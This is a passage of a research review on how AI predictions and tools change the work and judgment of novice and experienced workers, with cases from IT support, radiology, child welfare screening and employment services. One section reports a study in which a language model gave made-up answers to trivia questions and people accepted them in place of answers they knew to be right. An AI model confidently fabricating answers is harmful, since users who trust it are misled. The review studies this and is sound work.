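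The 153 participants worked in IT support at a large Indian technology company. Part of their job is to resolve "tickets", which are requests for help with things like passwords and access rights. The company has more than 7,000 runbooks, which are instructions for solving recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new tool compares the text of a ticket with past tickets, lists the runbooks that fit best, and carries out the one the worker picks. The worker still has to check details such as the server address. The tool makes recommendations without a language model.

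Each worker had four hours to solve eight tickets, four by hand and four with the tool. For most workers, the two sets had the same four problems with small changes. Workers were randomly assigned to start with or without the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right for about 90 percent of tickets, but nobody told the workers this.

Overall, the tool made no clear difference. Workers resolved 70 percent of tickets with it and 68 percent without it. The average concealed large differences by experience:

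| Years of IT experience | Change with the tool, all tickets | Change with the tool, problems seen for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 points | −29 points |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 points | −1 point (not significant) |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| Over 9 | −5 points (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |

The right-hand column leaves out problems that the worker had already met in the other half of the session, in case having solved them before made them easier. The loss for the newest workers and the gain for those with six to nine years of experience remain, and Allen and Choudhury read this check as confirming their main result. The gain for those with three to six years disappears, but that estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 18. It is therefore safer to say that workers with middling experience did best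 than to say how much experience they needed before they benefited.

Allen and Choudhury explain the pattern with two opposing forces, ability and aversion. Workers' ability to judge the tool's advice grows quickly in their first years on the job and then levels off. Their aversion to the advice keeps growing, because they trust their own judgment more as they gain experience. The benefit from the tool should therefore rise with experience and then fall.

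The logs are reasonably consistent with this explanation. Workers rejected a correct top suggestion on 14 percent of tickets and accepted a wrong one on 6 percent, so under-reliance was the more common mistake. Both the newest and the most experienced workers were prone to it, usually because they "released" the ticket, leaving it for someone to solve by hand later. The newest workers released difficult tickets, which took comparable colleagues about nine minutes longer than the tickets the newest workers attempted. The most experienced workers released tickets that were no harder than the rest, as we would expect if they distrusted the suggestions, while novices released tickets they couldn't judge.

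In interviews, workers with two or three years of experience said they hadn't known what to do with some tickets. They thought it was easier to solve a ticket by hand than to repair the damage if the tool got it wrong. A worker with 13 years of experience complained that the tool gave too little information, so that "we would just be executing the runbook blindly". Other experienced workers talked about what would happen if a key server went down. These accounts are plausible, but the interviewers had just told the experienced workers that people like them tended to reject good advice. They were explaining that result, and may not have been reporting what they had thought at the time.

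The loss of 21 points probably makes the novices look worse than they were. The experiment counted a ticket as a failure if the worker handed it back, whereas at work someone would have solved it later. Handing a ticket back is quite sensible for a worker who can't tell whether a runbook will cause damage. It would have been less sensible if the novices had known that the tool was about 90 percent accurate.

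The experiment offers little evidence on whether novices are misled more. The tool's top suggestion was wrong for about 60 of 612 tickets, and workers accepted it for about 38 of those. These cases are too few to compare across four experience groups.

### Practice and seniority

Years of experience combine at least two things: how often a person has done the task and how senior she is. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2024) separated these two in *Friend or Foe?*. They built an AI tool for medical chart coding, the translation of patients' records into standard codes, and studied its use by coders at a publicly traded company.

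Coders who had done more of this task gained more from the tool, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lower trust in the tool, which they think probably came from the seniors' broader responsibilities. A press release on the study, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), adds that senior workers were more sensitive to the tool's imperfections. The veterans in the Indian company said something similar about servers going down.

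The distinction between practice and seniority could also explain the IT experiment. The two usually grow together, so a study that records only years of experience will show the benefit of practice early on and the drawback of seniority later. But a caseworker who has screened thousands of calls in one county and then takes a junior job in another has plenty of practice and little seniority, so she should gain more than either a beginner or a supervisor. The chart coding study measured productivity, however, and a coder can become more productive without getting better at difficult judgments.

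Novices gained most in customer support and least in the other two workplaces, and it is unclear why. One plausible reason is that the tools differed in how much a person had to know to use their output. Any fluent agent can see whether a drafted reply answers the customer, and a clumsy reply does little damage. A runbook labelled "Start AWS Cluster" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what starting a cluster will do. If this explanation is right, novices gain most where they can use the advice without having to judge it. But it is a guess, because the firms, tools and outcomes also differed.

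### Wrong advice on medical images

In a workplace, it is often hard to tell which suggestions were wrong. Medical researchers can use scans whose correct readings they already know and attach wrong suggestions to some of them.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers showed each mammogram with a rating they had chosen themselves but attributed to a fictional new AI product. They made the first 10 ratings correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

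In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at each of 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery). The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly and the share of falsely marked brain scans that they correctly rated as unremarkable.

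| Reader's experience | Mammograms, right advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no advice | Brain scans, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience made little difference on the mammograms when the advice was right, with all groups scoring within three percentage points of each other. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got fewer than half right.

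The mammogram figures do not show how many of the radiologists' errors were caused by the advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion on every image, so we can't tell how many of those 12 they would have read correctly without one.

The brain scan study is better evidence because the same people read the same scans with and without help. All three groups started at nearly the same level, so a lower starting point can't explain why the inexperienced readers fell by 40 points and the very experienced ones didn't fall. But each group had only three readers, so one easily misled reader could account for much of the result. A reader also counted as misled if her rating changed from "unremarkable" to slightly suspicious, which is a milder error than diagnosing an aneurysm.

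How much this weakness costs novices overall depends on how often the machine is wrong. In the main set of mammograms the suggestion was right 70 percent of the time. Putting the figures from the table into the formula gives

inexperienced readers: 0.70 × 0.797 + 0.30 × 0.198 = 0.62

very experienced readers: 0.70 × 0.823 + 0.30 × 0.455 = 0.71

The gap between them is about nine and a half points before rounding, and almost eight of those points come from the images with wrong advice. If the suggestions had been right 95 percent of the time and r and s had stayed the same, the gap would have been less than four points. But s would probably have changed, since people who have learned to trust a machine tend to check it less.

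Novices may also be unable to make full use of correct advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists were given risk estimates produced by a language model. Misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady. But even with correct estimates, the early-stage trainees, like the new IT workers, often failed at part of the task. They put only 44 percent of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS category, although they chose the right next step for the patient in 92 percent. The researchers acknowledge that some of this difficulty came from a lack of skill unrelated to the AI.

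In all three imaging experiments, less experienced readers did worse when the advice was wrong. Dell'Acqua found the opposite pattern among recruiters, so this may not hold for other kinds of work.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A new caseworker who can't make sense of a file can admit it and ask her supervisor instead of making a decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint covering five experiments with 3,132 people, reports that people almost stopped admitting they didn't know once a language model was available.

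Participants answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Online text rarely mentions such details, so its answers were made up. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, rather than studying workers using a tool in their job, and did not compare people with different levels of experience.

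In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the time without the model and 6 percent of the time when they could consult it. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The model's answers also replaced correct ones. Across the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5 percent of questions right without the model and 9.2 percent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

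Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. When every question came with a reminder of these stakes, people with access to the model asked it for advice less often and got 16 percent right instead of 11. They also declined 8 percent of the time instead of 2, but people without the model declined 41 percent of the time with the same stakes. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the results were similar.

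Because of how the researchers chose the questions, these figures don't measure how often a language model misleads people in general. In the formula, q was close to zero, so the experiments measured almost only s. Newer models often got most of the questions right, although the three that Marcoccia and colleagues tried all failed on the hardest one. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

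The experiments can't show that novices are misled more than experts, but they do point to a risk that matters more for novices, which is that people may say "I don't know" less often when they have a prediction. Novices have more reason to say it because they know less, and organisations depend on new staff saying it. If a new caseworker used to bring a third of her files to her supervisor and now brings one in twenty, the supervisor has far fewer chances to catch her mistakes and teach her.

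The IT workers behaved quite differently, giving back many tickets even though the advice was usually right. One difference is that releasing a ticket was a normal part of their process. Another is that a wrong runbook could do real damage, such as crashing a server, whereas the film buffs risked losing only ten cents. The form of the advice may also matter, since the film buffs' model answered the question directly and the IT tool gave a list of labels.

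### What years of experience stand for

The researchers in these studies could vary access to the tool, the order of the tickets or the correctness of the advice. They did not assign experience at random, and could not have randomly assigned years on the job. Studies that were large enough can therefore show the tool's effect within a group of novices or a group of experts. They do not show that experience caused the difference between the groups, because experienced people differ from novices in other ways.

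Novices and experienced workers often do different work, which could explain some of the difference in their results. The Indian company gave each of its three staff levels a separate pool of tickets, so people with more experience mostly faced different problems. Allen and Choudhury repeated their analysis within the middle level alone and found the same rise and fall, which makes the tickets a less likely explanation. Alibaba's system uses agents' past performance to match them with customers. The top agents may therefore have had different customers, which could account for some of their decline.

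Experienced workers are also the ones who stayed. Some of the people who started with them found the job too hard and left, and some of the best were promoted. Comparing beginners with ten-year veterans therefore partly means comparing everyone who gets hired with the few who remain. The assistant can also change who remains: Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer agents quit once they had it, mainly because newer ones stayed. If the agents who stayed because of it had been struggling, they would have lowered the average performance of novices with the assistant, and the true gain would be larger than the measured one.

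Researchers can give novices some of the knowledge that usually comes with experience. Allen and Choudhury describe an earlier experiment by Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, in which people new to patents used an algorithmic tool to look for earlier inventions. Only those who also had access to expert patent examiners' knowledge, which pointed to key information the tool had missed, could make good use of its results. If that holds elsewhere, some of the apparent effect of experience comes from knowing a few specific weaknesses in the tool. A child welfare agency could teach a new caseworker these in her first week, for instance by having a veteran review old cases with her in which the risk score was high but the child turned out to be safe.

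## Do the reasons novices give change, or only their decisions?

Training new staff in the weaknesses of one particular tool becomes outdated when the tool changes. An organisation could instead teach them a general skill, such as how to argue from causes to effects, but they might not use it when a machine offers ready answers. Asirvatham and colleagues tested this kind of general training alongside access to a language model in a trial with 1,053 first-year students. They scored the students' reasoning separately from the quality of the students' advice, so the trial can show whether one changed without the other.

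### Training, ChatGPT, both or neither

In the trial's 2×2 design, 256 students got only training in causal reasoning, 197 got only ChatGPT running GPT-4o, 351 got both and 249 got neither.

The training was a short game of 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It used worked examples to show how to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why a cause has its effect, and name conditions under which a claim would fail. Students got feedback on every answer. The untrained groups answered the same questions without the examples or feedback.

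Everyone then read the same business case about Bocconi University's shop, which sells mostly to current students and their families and hardly at all to the university's more than 144,000 alumni. The students had to advise the shop on how to make alumni aware of its products and get them to buy. Those who had played the training game also saw a reminder to use the skills they had learned in it. According to the paper's main text, students had 45 minutes for the case. But according to the appendix, the whole session took about 45 minutes, including the game and a survey, so they probably had less time to write.

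Twenty master's students rated the advice from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and purchases. Three of them read each text, without knowing which group it came from. GPT-5 scored the reasoning from the text alone. The table shows the estimated change in points on these scales, compared with students who had neither treatment.

| | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
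| Raters' score for the advice | −0.11 | +0.86 | +0.83 |
| Coherent logic | +0.07 | +0.21 | +0.52 |
| Mechanisms | +0.24 | −0.01 | +0.36 |
| Falsifiability | +0.87 | +0.03 | +1.10 |

Access to ChatGPT raised the score raters gave by about 0.86 points from an estimated 2.09, a large effect of about one standard deviation. These figures are adjusted for differences between the groups. Without the adjustment, students with neither treatment averaged 2.24 and ChatGPT added 0.83. ChatGPT also made the arguments more coherent, but on its own it did not lead students to explain why their plan would work or say what would prove it wrong. The training led students to do both but did not raise the score.

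Raters thought the students with ChatGPT gave better advice, but those students didn't give more of the reasons that the training taught. The trained students did give more of those reasons, but the raters didn't think their advice was better.

Training raised falsifiability scores by 0.87, the largest gain in the table for a single treatment, but from a very low base. Calculating roughly from the published averages, students with neither treatment scored about 1.4 and trained students about 2.3. Under GPT-5's instructions, a remark like "Results may vary" earns 2 points and "This works best for alumni in corporate settings" earns 3. The average trained student therefore wrote something between the two, which is an improvement but not a rigorous test of a business plan.

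Students with both treatments named more mechanisms and more conditions than students with training alone. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that having a capable tool available doesn't stop people from using a skill. That is encouraging, but these students had learned the skill minutes earlier and had just read a reminder to use it, which a trainee who took a course months ago doesn't get.

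The researchers assigned treatments to whole classes, not individual students, and there were only 13 classes. Three classes got training alone, three got ChatGPT alone, and three got neither. If one lecturer had recently covered marketing, her class's good advice would look like an effect of the treatment. The paper's margins of error treat the students as 50 separate groups, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Differences between classes can hardly explain a gain of 0.86, but they could much more easily explain the loss of 0.11 from training, which is not statistically significant without the adjustment for differences between the groups.

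Four of the paper's 12 authors have worked for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor. OpenAI also makes the model that the students used and the one that scored their reasoning. The result for the advice itself is fairly well protected against this conflict of interest, because the researchers registered their plans in advance and the raters were humans who didn't know which group each piece of advice came from. The coherence score is less protected, because GPT-5 may give higher scores to prose that another OpenAI model helped to write. That bias would not explain why ChatGPT alone did not change the other two reasoning scores.

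Asirvatham and colleagues also frame the trial differently in different versions. In the version for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, they call the combination of treatments a net benefit, because each outcome improves with at least one of them and neither does any harm. In the August 2026 version, they put more emphasis on the fact that the training did not raise the score. The two versions would give rather different impressions to someone deciding whether to pay for the training alone.

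### Graders who reward the usual answer

The way the texts were graded may help explain why the training didn't raise the score. Under the graders' instructions, a plan earned top marks for awareness if it had many channels and concrete tactics, such as alumni groups on LinkedIn, reunion events and limited-edition collections for each decade. Saying when the plan would fail earned no credit. With a limit of about 180 words, a student who included a sentence on such conditions had less room for another tactic. Each grader also had only ten hours, including three for their own training, which left less than three minutes for each of about 158 texts.

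Asirvatham and colleagues estimated that, with the treatments and the other main features of the text held constant, each extra point for falsifiability was associated with a score 0.16 lower, and each extra point for mechanisms with a score 0.24 lower. Training raised falsifiability by 0.87 points, which corresponds to a score about 0.14 lower (0.87 × 0.16). That is enough by itself to account for the 0.11 that trained students lost.

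The same method suggests what the raters liked about the ChatGPT texts. These contained about 2.25 more ideas each, and each extra idea went with 0.11 more points, so the number of ideas accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.86-point effect. Better coherence accounts for about another 0.12. After the researchers also adjusted for the variety of ideas and the writing style, 0.36 points remained. They describe this as about half of the effect, though it is closer to two-fifths, and conclude that ChatGPT improved the substance of the advice as well as its presentation.

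These calculations are less reliable than the trial itself because students were not randomly assigned to write about mechanisms. Those who did may have differed in other ways. For instance, they may have known less about marketing and filled the space with theory.

Training also made the students' ideas more varied within each text and more different from everyone else's, both by about half a standard deviation. ChatGPT alone had no clear effect on how much students' ideas differed from one another's. The raters liked variety within a text, but they scored a text about 0.3 points lower if its ideas were one standard deviation further than average from everyone else's.

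Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people who want original answers need to make originality part of the assessment. This is reasonable, but their measure of distance can't distinguish an original idea from a bad one, so an unusual plan would score well even if it were impractical. Nobody tested whether the unusual plans would have sold more hoodies to alumni, so the raters may have been right to mark them down. The raters had also been told to judge awareness and purchases, and giving fewer points to a text with fewer tactics was consistent with those instructions.

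A second measure of quality has a similar problem. The researchers asked a marketing professor, a manager of the shop and a knowledgeable alumnus for advice, then used a language model to calculate how similar each student's text was to theirs. The experts did not judge the students' advice themselves. Using ChatGPT made the students' texts more similar to those of all three experts. The students' advice may have improved, or ChatGPT and the experts may both tend to give the usual answer.

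The usual answer is also easier to grade. Raters agreed more on the work of students who had only ChatGPT (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on that of students who had only training (0.32). Their agreement on the training-only group was little better than on students who had neither. A manager might well take consistent marks as evidence that the assessment works.

Suppose the new caseworker's supervisor grades her notes against a checklist. A note listing "visible injury, repeated reports" would score well. She would get no credit for writing that she would close the file if the school nurse had seen the child fall, even though the supervisor would then know exactly what to check. If she learns what earns credit, she will stop writing such notes. With a language model, she can score well without ever thinking about what would change her mind.

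### Explaining the score away

A risk score without an explanation leaves people to find their own reasons. In Douglas County, Colorado, only some child welfare teams could see scores, and those teams had to finish their first discussion of a report before opening its score. Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, so they could examine the reasons teams gave before seeing a score.

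The county's regular caseworkers took part in these meetings, and not all of them were novices. The researchers did not select them for inexperience, and could not follow individuals from one meeting to the next to see whether newer staff reacted differently.

The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They spent most of that time reading the family's history and the new allegation, and less than three minutes initially discussing what to do. When the score then matched their view, they noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view.

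Caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores because they couldn't clearly tell from them whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless because the team had to either investigate or not. The screen also showed, as a percentage, how often the agency would be expected to remove children at each score. A team could have used these percentages to decide what level of risk justified an investigation, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

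The teams said the most about scores that contradicted their judgment, mostly to criticize them. They argued that the score gave too much weight to old history or to a single problem such as alcohol, or that it left out things they knew about the family. One team decided against investigating a report of neglect and then saw a score of 19, which indicated high risk. A caseworker responded that the child wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

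Some of these objections were sound. The score left out the current report, so it could not reflect a new injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Other objections were guesses. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training on the tool, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

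Boyacı and colleagues' model predicts that people think harder after a surprising signal. The teams in Douglas County seem to have done so, but they mostly used the extra thought to defend the decision they had already made. Discussion time alone would therefore have given the false impression that the scores were making them more careful.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After the team saw a score of 16, one member brought up the child's cuts again. The cuts might have come from scratching, but nobody had been able to rule out abuse. In the second, a team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After the team saw a score of 20, a caseworker said she wasn't comfortable setting the report aside, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the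 open case.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the score and whether teams chose to investigate. This is only weak evidence that the score didn't affect decisions, because the sample is small and a sensible decision depends heavily on the current allegation, which the score ignores. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more eager to show that they could think for themselves.

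When people see the score probably matters more than any of this. A new caseworker who sees a 17 before she has formed a view has no earlier decision to defend, unlike a team that sees the score just after arguing its way to a decision. She also has no colleagues to remind her of what the score leaves out. The transcripts may therefore understate how much a score would affect her reasons.

### More meetings, nearly the same forecasts

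Employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg gave their views as numbers, so writing skill could not improve them. At the first meeting with each client, they answered questions about things like the client's motivation and self-confidence, and gave their own forecast before any prediction appeared. They were regular staff and, as a group, not novices.

Seeing a prediction barely changed those forecasts, and Arni and Körtner found the small additional change mainly among clients predicted to be unemployed only briefly. Caseworkers who barely revised their forecasts were close to the statistical ideal, because the predictions were very inaccurate. They explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3 percent. The predictions did point in the right direction about 60 percent of the time, so caseworkers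 could learn a little from them.

The caseworkers' behaviour changed more than their forecasts, but their extra meetings went to clients who were predicted to be unemployed for 90 days or less. The canton had instead wanted the predictions to get early help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The clients with short predicted unemployment also found work sooner, with no sign that they took worse-paid jobs.

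Arni and Körtner's explanation is blame. Supervisors monitor how long clients stay unemployed, and a short prediction makes a long spell look like the caseworker's fault. In their model, a supervisor expects the client to find work within κ times the predicted duration p. If the caseworker expects the client to take b̃ days without extra help, the effort needed to meet that deadline is

e = 1 − κp / b̃

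where e is the share by which her effort shortens the spell. Suppose κ is 1 and she expects 120 days. A prediction of 110 days means that she has to shorten the spell by 8 percent, but a prediction of 80 days means that she has to shorten it by a third. She has a reason to work harder on the client with the short prediction even if she doesn't believe it.

A fuller version of the model allows for luck, so effort reduces the risk of missing the deadline but doesn't eliminate it. Effort is then most worthwhile when the deadline is tight but achievable. This fits the data, in which caseworkers reacted most strongly when they too had expected a short spell. However, Arni and Körtner developed the model to explain these results, so the fit is not an independent test. They also assume, but do not test, that caseworkers worried about how supervisors would interpret the predictions.

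Arni and Körtner found that, among clients for whom caseworkers saw no prediction, caseworkers did not meet more often with those they expected to find work quickly. This counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy clients.

Nobody asked the caseworkers why they had scheduled the extra meetings. If asked, they might well have cited the client's good prospects or the need to keep up momentum, which would have been respectable reasons. If the blame explanation is right, a reader of their files could not have known that the prediction had influenced their decisions.

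### Law students and shaded text

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) studied 206 students from law schools of varying rank, who are closer to novices. The students read three complaints (the documents that open lawsuits). Reading a complaint and reporting back is a typical job for a junior lawyer. The machine provided a one-sentence summary, highlighting, or both, and a control group had neither. It did not predict who would win or recommend anything.

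The highlighting came from the same model as the summary. It shaded each word more darkly the more that word had influenced the summary, so it also gave a rough explanation of the machine's output. (Whether explanations help novices to reason is a larger matter.)

For each complaint, the students answered factual questions, rated whether the plaintiff deserved to win, and explained their rating in their own words. The ratings can reveal undue influence. A machine's summary of a complaint isn't evidence, so if students who saw one rated the case differently, the summary would have distorted their judgment. The researchers collected the explanations to see how much effort students put into them and how good they were.

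Highlighting reduced the time students needed by about 30 percent, and Nielsen and colleagues found no change in the quality of the students' work. Summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students given both were faster than students given neither, but slower than students given only highlighting.

If machines help people mainly by reducing their mental load, the summaries should have helped. But they were perhaps too short to test that idea, since one sentence does little to help someone answer a question about which state a company's address is in.

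The students who finished early might have read only the highlighted words. In a parallel study with the same participants, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change the share of time students spent on each section of a complaint. This makes it less likely that students skipped text, although they could still have jumped between highlighted words within a section.

The researchers also chose only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish, a standard met by 58 of the 100 complaints they could have used. The experiment therefore shows that good help can save time without obvious harm, but it doesn't show what the students would have written if the summary had misstated the claim.

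### Better reasons or better writing?

In the merchandising trial, the texts by students who had ChatGPT are poor evidence of reasoning, because nobody knows how much of each text the student worked out herself. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the students acquired knowledge or only obtained output. They invited students to share their ChatGPT conversations, which would help settle this if the students who copied were as willing to share as the rest.

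The students who had training but no ChatGPT are much more informative, because they had to come up with everything they wrote themselves. But they had just learned that good arguments mention conditions, and had read on-screen instructions to use what they had learned. A student could have written the same plan she would have written without the training and then added a line about recent graduates being short of money, and GPT-5 would have given her credit for falsifiability.

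The variety of the trained students' ideas is harder to dismiss in this way. The game was about city policy and contained no hints about selling hoodies, and nobody asked these students for unusual recommendations. Yet their recommendations changed, not just the caveats. This is the best evidence in the trial that some students were thinking differently, at least for the rest of that class.

Students who received both the training and ChatGPT may have thought of the extra mechanisms and conditions themselves, or they may have known to ask ChatGPT for them. Knowing what to ask for has some value, but it won't help a student much in a meeting where she has to spot the flaw in a plan on her own.

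The Douglas County procedure avoids the problem of borrowed words. Teams also discussed the case before they opened the score, so what they said first cannot have been a reaction to it. When someone returned to the child's cuts after seeing the score of 16, they were evidently reconsidering the evidence because of the score. It is less clear why the cuts were more persuasive the second time. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision because of the score, so some may have returned to the evidence to look for a safer decision.

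Forecasts like those in Fribourg can show that a belief has changed without anyone having to interpret a written explanation, but they don't show which facts changed it. A second forecast immediately after the prediction, rather than three months later, would have isolated the prediction's effect much better. The law students' ratings also avoid a problem with written explanations, because a student can't make a rating look more thoughtful than it is. But two students can agree that the plaintiff should win for quite different reasons, and only one of them may have understood the case.

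A simple follow-up question would have tested understanding more directly in the merchandising trial. After the students had handed in their advice and closed ChatGPT, the researchers could have told them that most alumni live abroad and that shipping costs more than a T-shirt, then asked what they would change. Students who knew why their plan was supposed to work could have said which part no longer did, whereas students who had copied a plan, even a coherent one, would have had to think about it for the first time.

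## Does the prediction help more in simple cases or in complex ones?

Every student in the merchandising trial had the same case, so the results can't show whether the effects of ChatGPT and the training depend on how hard the problem is. In most jobs, the cases vary a lot. A new caseworker can probably handle a clear report of a broken arm without a score, so a tool that helps her only with reports like that isn't much use.

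Theory supports either answer. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a prediction is less useful in a complex setting because the machine can identify fewer of the possible situations. But if a prediction helps mainly by reducing mental load, it should be more useful when there is a lot to read.

The evidence on novices in complex cases is indirect. The most direct test would randomly assign predictions to some newly hired workers, sort their cases into simple and complex beforehand, and compare both the decisions and the written reasons. The closest experiments have only part of this design. Two field trials cover real cases of varying difficulty, but neither separates new staff from experienced colleagues. A third trial involves law students, who are beginners, but it compares different kinds of legal task.

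### Fewer injuries, no extra investigations

In the Colorado child protection trial, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families, rather than workers, to one of two groups. Each household was assigned the first time it came up during the 17-month trial and stayed in the same group. Teams could look up a score for households in one group. For the other group, the same screen showed that there was no score. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one, and they were free to ignore it.

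The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report. Children whose teams had access to scores averaged 0.034 fewer injury admissions than the other group's average of 0.166, or 21 percent fewer. This result alone is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.068), because chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time if the scores had no effect.

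Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment, such as injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to scores lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had preregistered the six kinds of visit but not the index. The total number of hospital visits barely changed, so the index probably didn't fall just because families were staying away from hospitals.

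Teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by investigating more of them. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without scores, and, surprisingly, a high score did not make an investigation more likely. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to scores, and on 6 percent when it did not. When teams had scores, the children they decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards. Because the agency investigated none of these children, the difference is a sign that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

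### Three kinds of complex referral

Almost all of the benefit went to children with complex referrals, whichever of the three measures Grimon and Mills used. The table gives changes in the harm index in standard deviations, so a negative number means less harm. The last column shows how much worse off the children with complex referrals were when teams had no score.

| Sign of a complex referral | Effect of scores, simple referrals | Effect of scores, complex referrals | Extra harm in complex referrals without scores |
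|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the team's notes | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Recent hospital visit | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.55 |

Grimon and Mills directly tested the difference between the effects in simple and complex referrals, which is the right comparison. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level for the first and third measures and at the 10 percent level for the second. The scores did no measurable harm in simple referrals. On the first two measures, the margins of error are wide enough that the benefit in simple referrals could be about as large as the average for all children.

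Scores may have helped less with simple referrals because those children were less likely to end up in hospital in the first place, which left less to improve. This could explain much of the result for recent hospital visits, since children with recent visits were in much more danger to begin with. It explains the result for uncertain notes poorly. Without scores, children with uncertain notes came to only slightly more harm than the rest, and access to scores eliminated that gap.

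The uncertain notes have a different problem because teams wrote them in the same meeting where they saw the score. Suppose a trivial-sounding call comes with a score of 19, and the surprised team writes "unclear" in its notes. The referral then counts as complex only because of the score. The same can happen with long discussions. Grimon and Mills found that scores did not change how often teams expressed uncertainty or talked for a long time, but scores could still have changed which referrals led them to do so.

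Of the three measures of complexity, only hospital visits were fixed before anyone saw a score. But teams could not see the children's medical records, so a referral could be complex by this measure without seeming difficult to them. The measure may identify children in greater danger rather than harder decisions. A manager who concludes from this trial that scores help with difficult decisions is relying mostly on the other two measures, which the scores could have affected.

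None of the three measures would be much use to an agency that wanted to show scores only where they help. Workers don't have the hospital records, and the team can't tell whether a referral will cause uncertainty or a long discussion until they discuss it.

### Less time on the history, more on what has changed

Scores improved decisions even though teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills explain this with cognitive load theory, which separates the effort caused by how information is presented from the effort the problem itself requires. Piecing together a family's past from scattered records is the first kind, and deciding whether a new allegation means that a child is in danger is the second. A score removes some of the first kind of effort, which leaves people more attention for the second.

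When the caseworker sees a 17 on the screen, she already knows that the family's history is serious. She can ask whether the bruises are new, who was looking after the child that day, and what another visit would achieve. Among children with the top score, 30 percent had been investigated within the previous year, so one more investigation might add little. A team that thinks this way will not follow the score mechanically, so we would expect the flat relationship between scores and investigations.

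The notes provide some support for this explanation. When a score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to use words about family structure, such as "sibling" or "custody" (p = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Both are relative increases of about 7 percent. The model that produces the scores uses no information about the current call, so a shift towards what is new in a family's situation fits the explanation well.

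These changes in wording are small, though, and the researchers chose which words to count. Some of the words, such as "history" and "previous", come up naturally when people discuss a score that summarises the past, so a team could use them more often without weighing the new allegation any better.

Another possibility is that seeing any number from 1 to 20, accurate or not, reminded people to think about the family's history. Merely opening the tool can't explain the difference, because teams without a score opened it too. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out this reminder effect, but they point out that the changes in discussion and decisions varied with the level of the score, which would be surprising if the value didn't matter at all.

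The mental load explanation also fits referrals with long records better than those with missing facts. If the team does not know whether the stepfather still lives in the house, the score does not supply the answer. It could only help by leaving the team more time to notice that the answer matters.

The timing of the score may also have mattered. In this county, a team member read out the account of the call, someone looked up the score, and then the team deliberated. In Douglas County, teams saw the score only after a first discussion, so its summary of the history could hardly have freed up attention for that discussion. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this is a hypothesis that a trial could test by varying when the team sees the score.

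### The inexperienced worker on an experienced team

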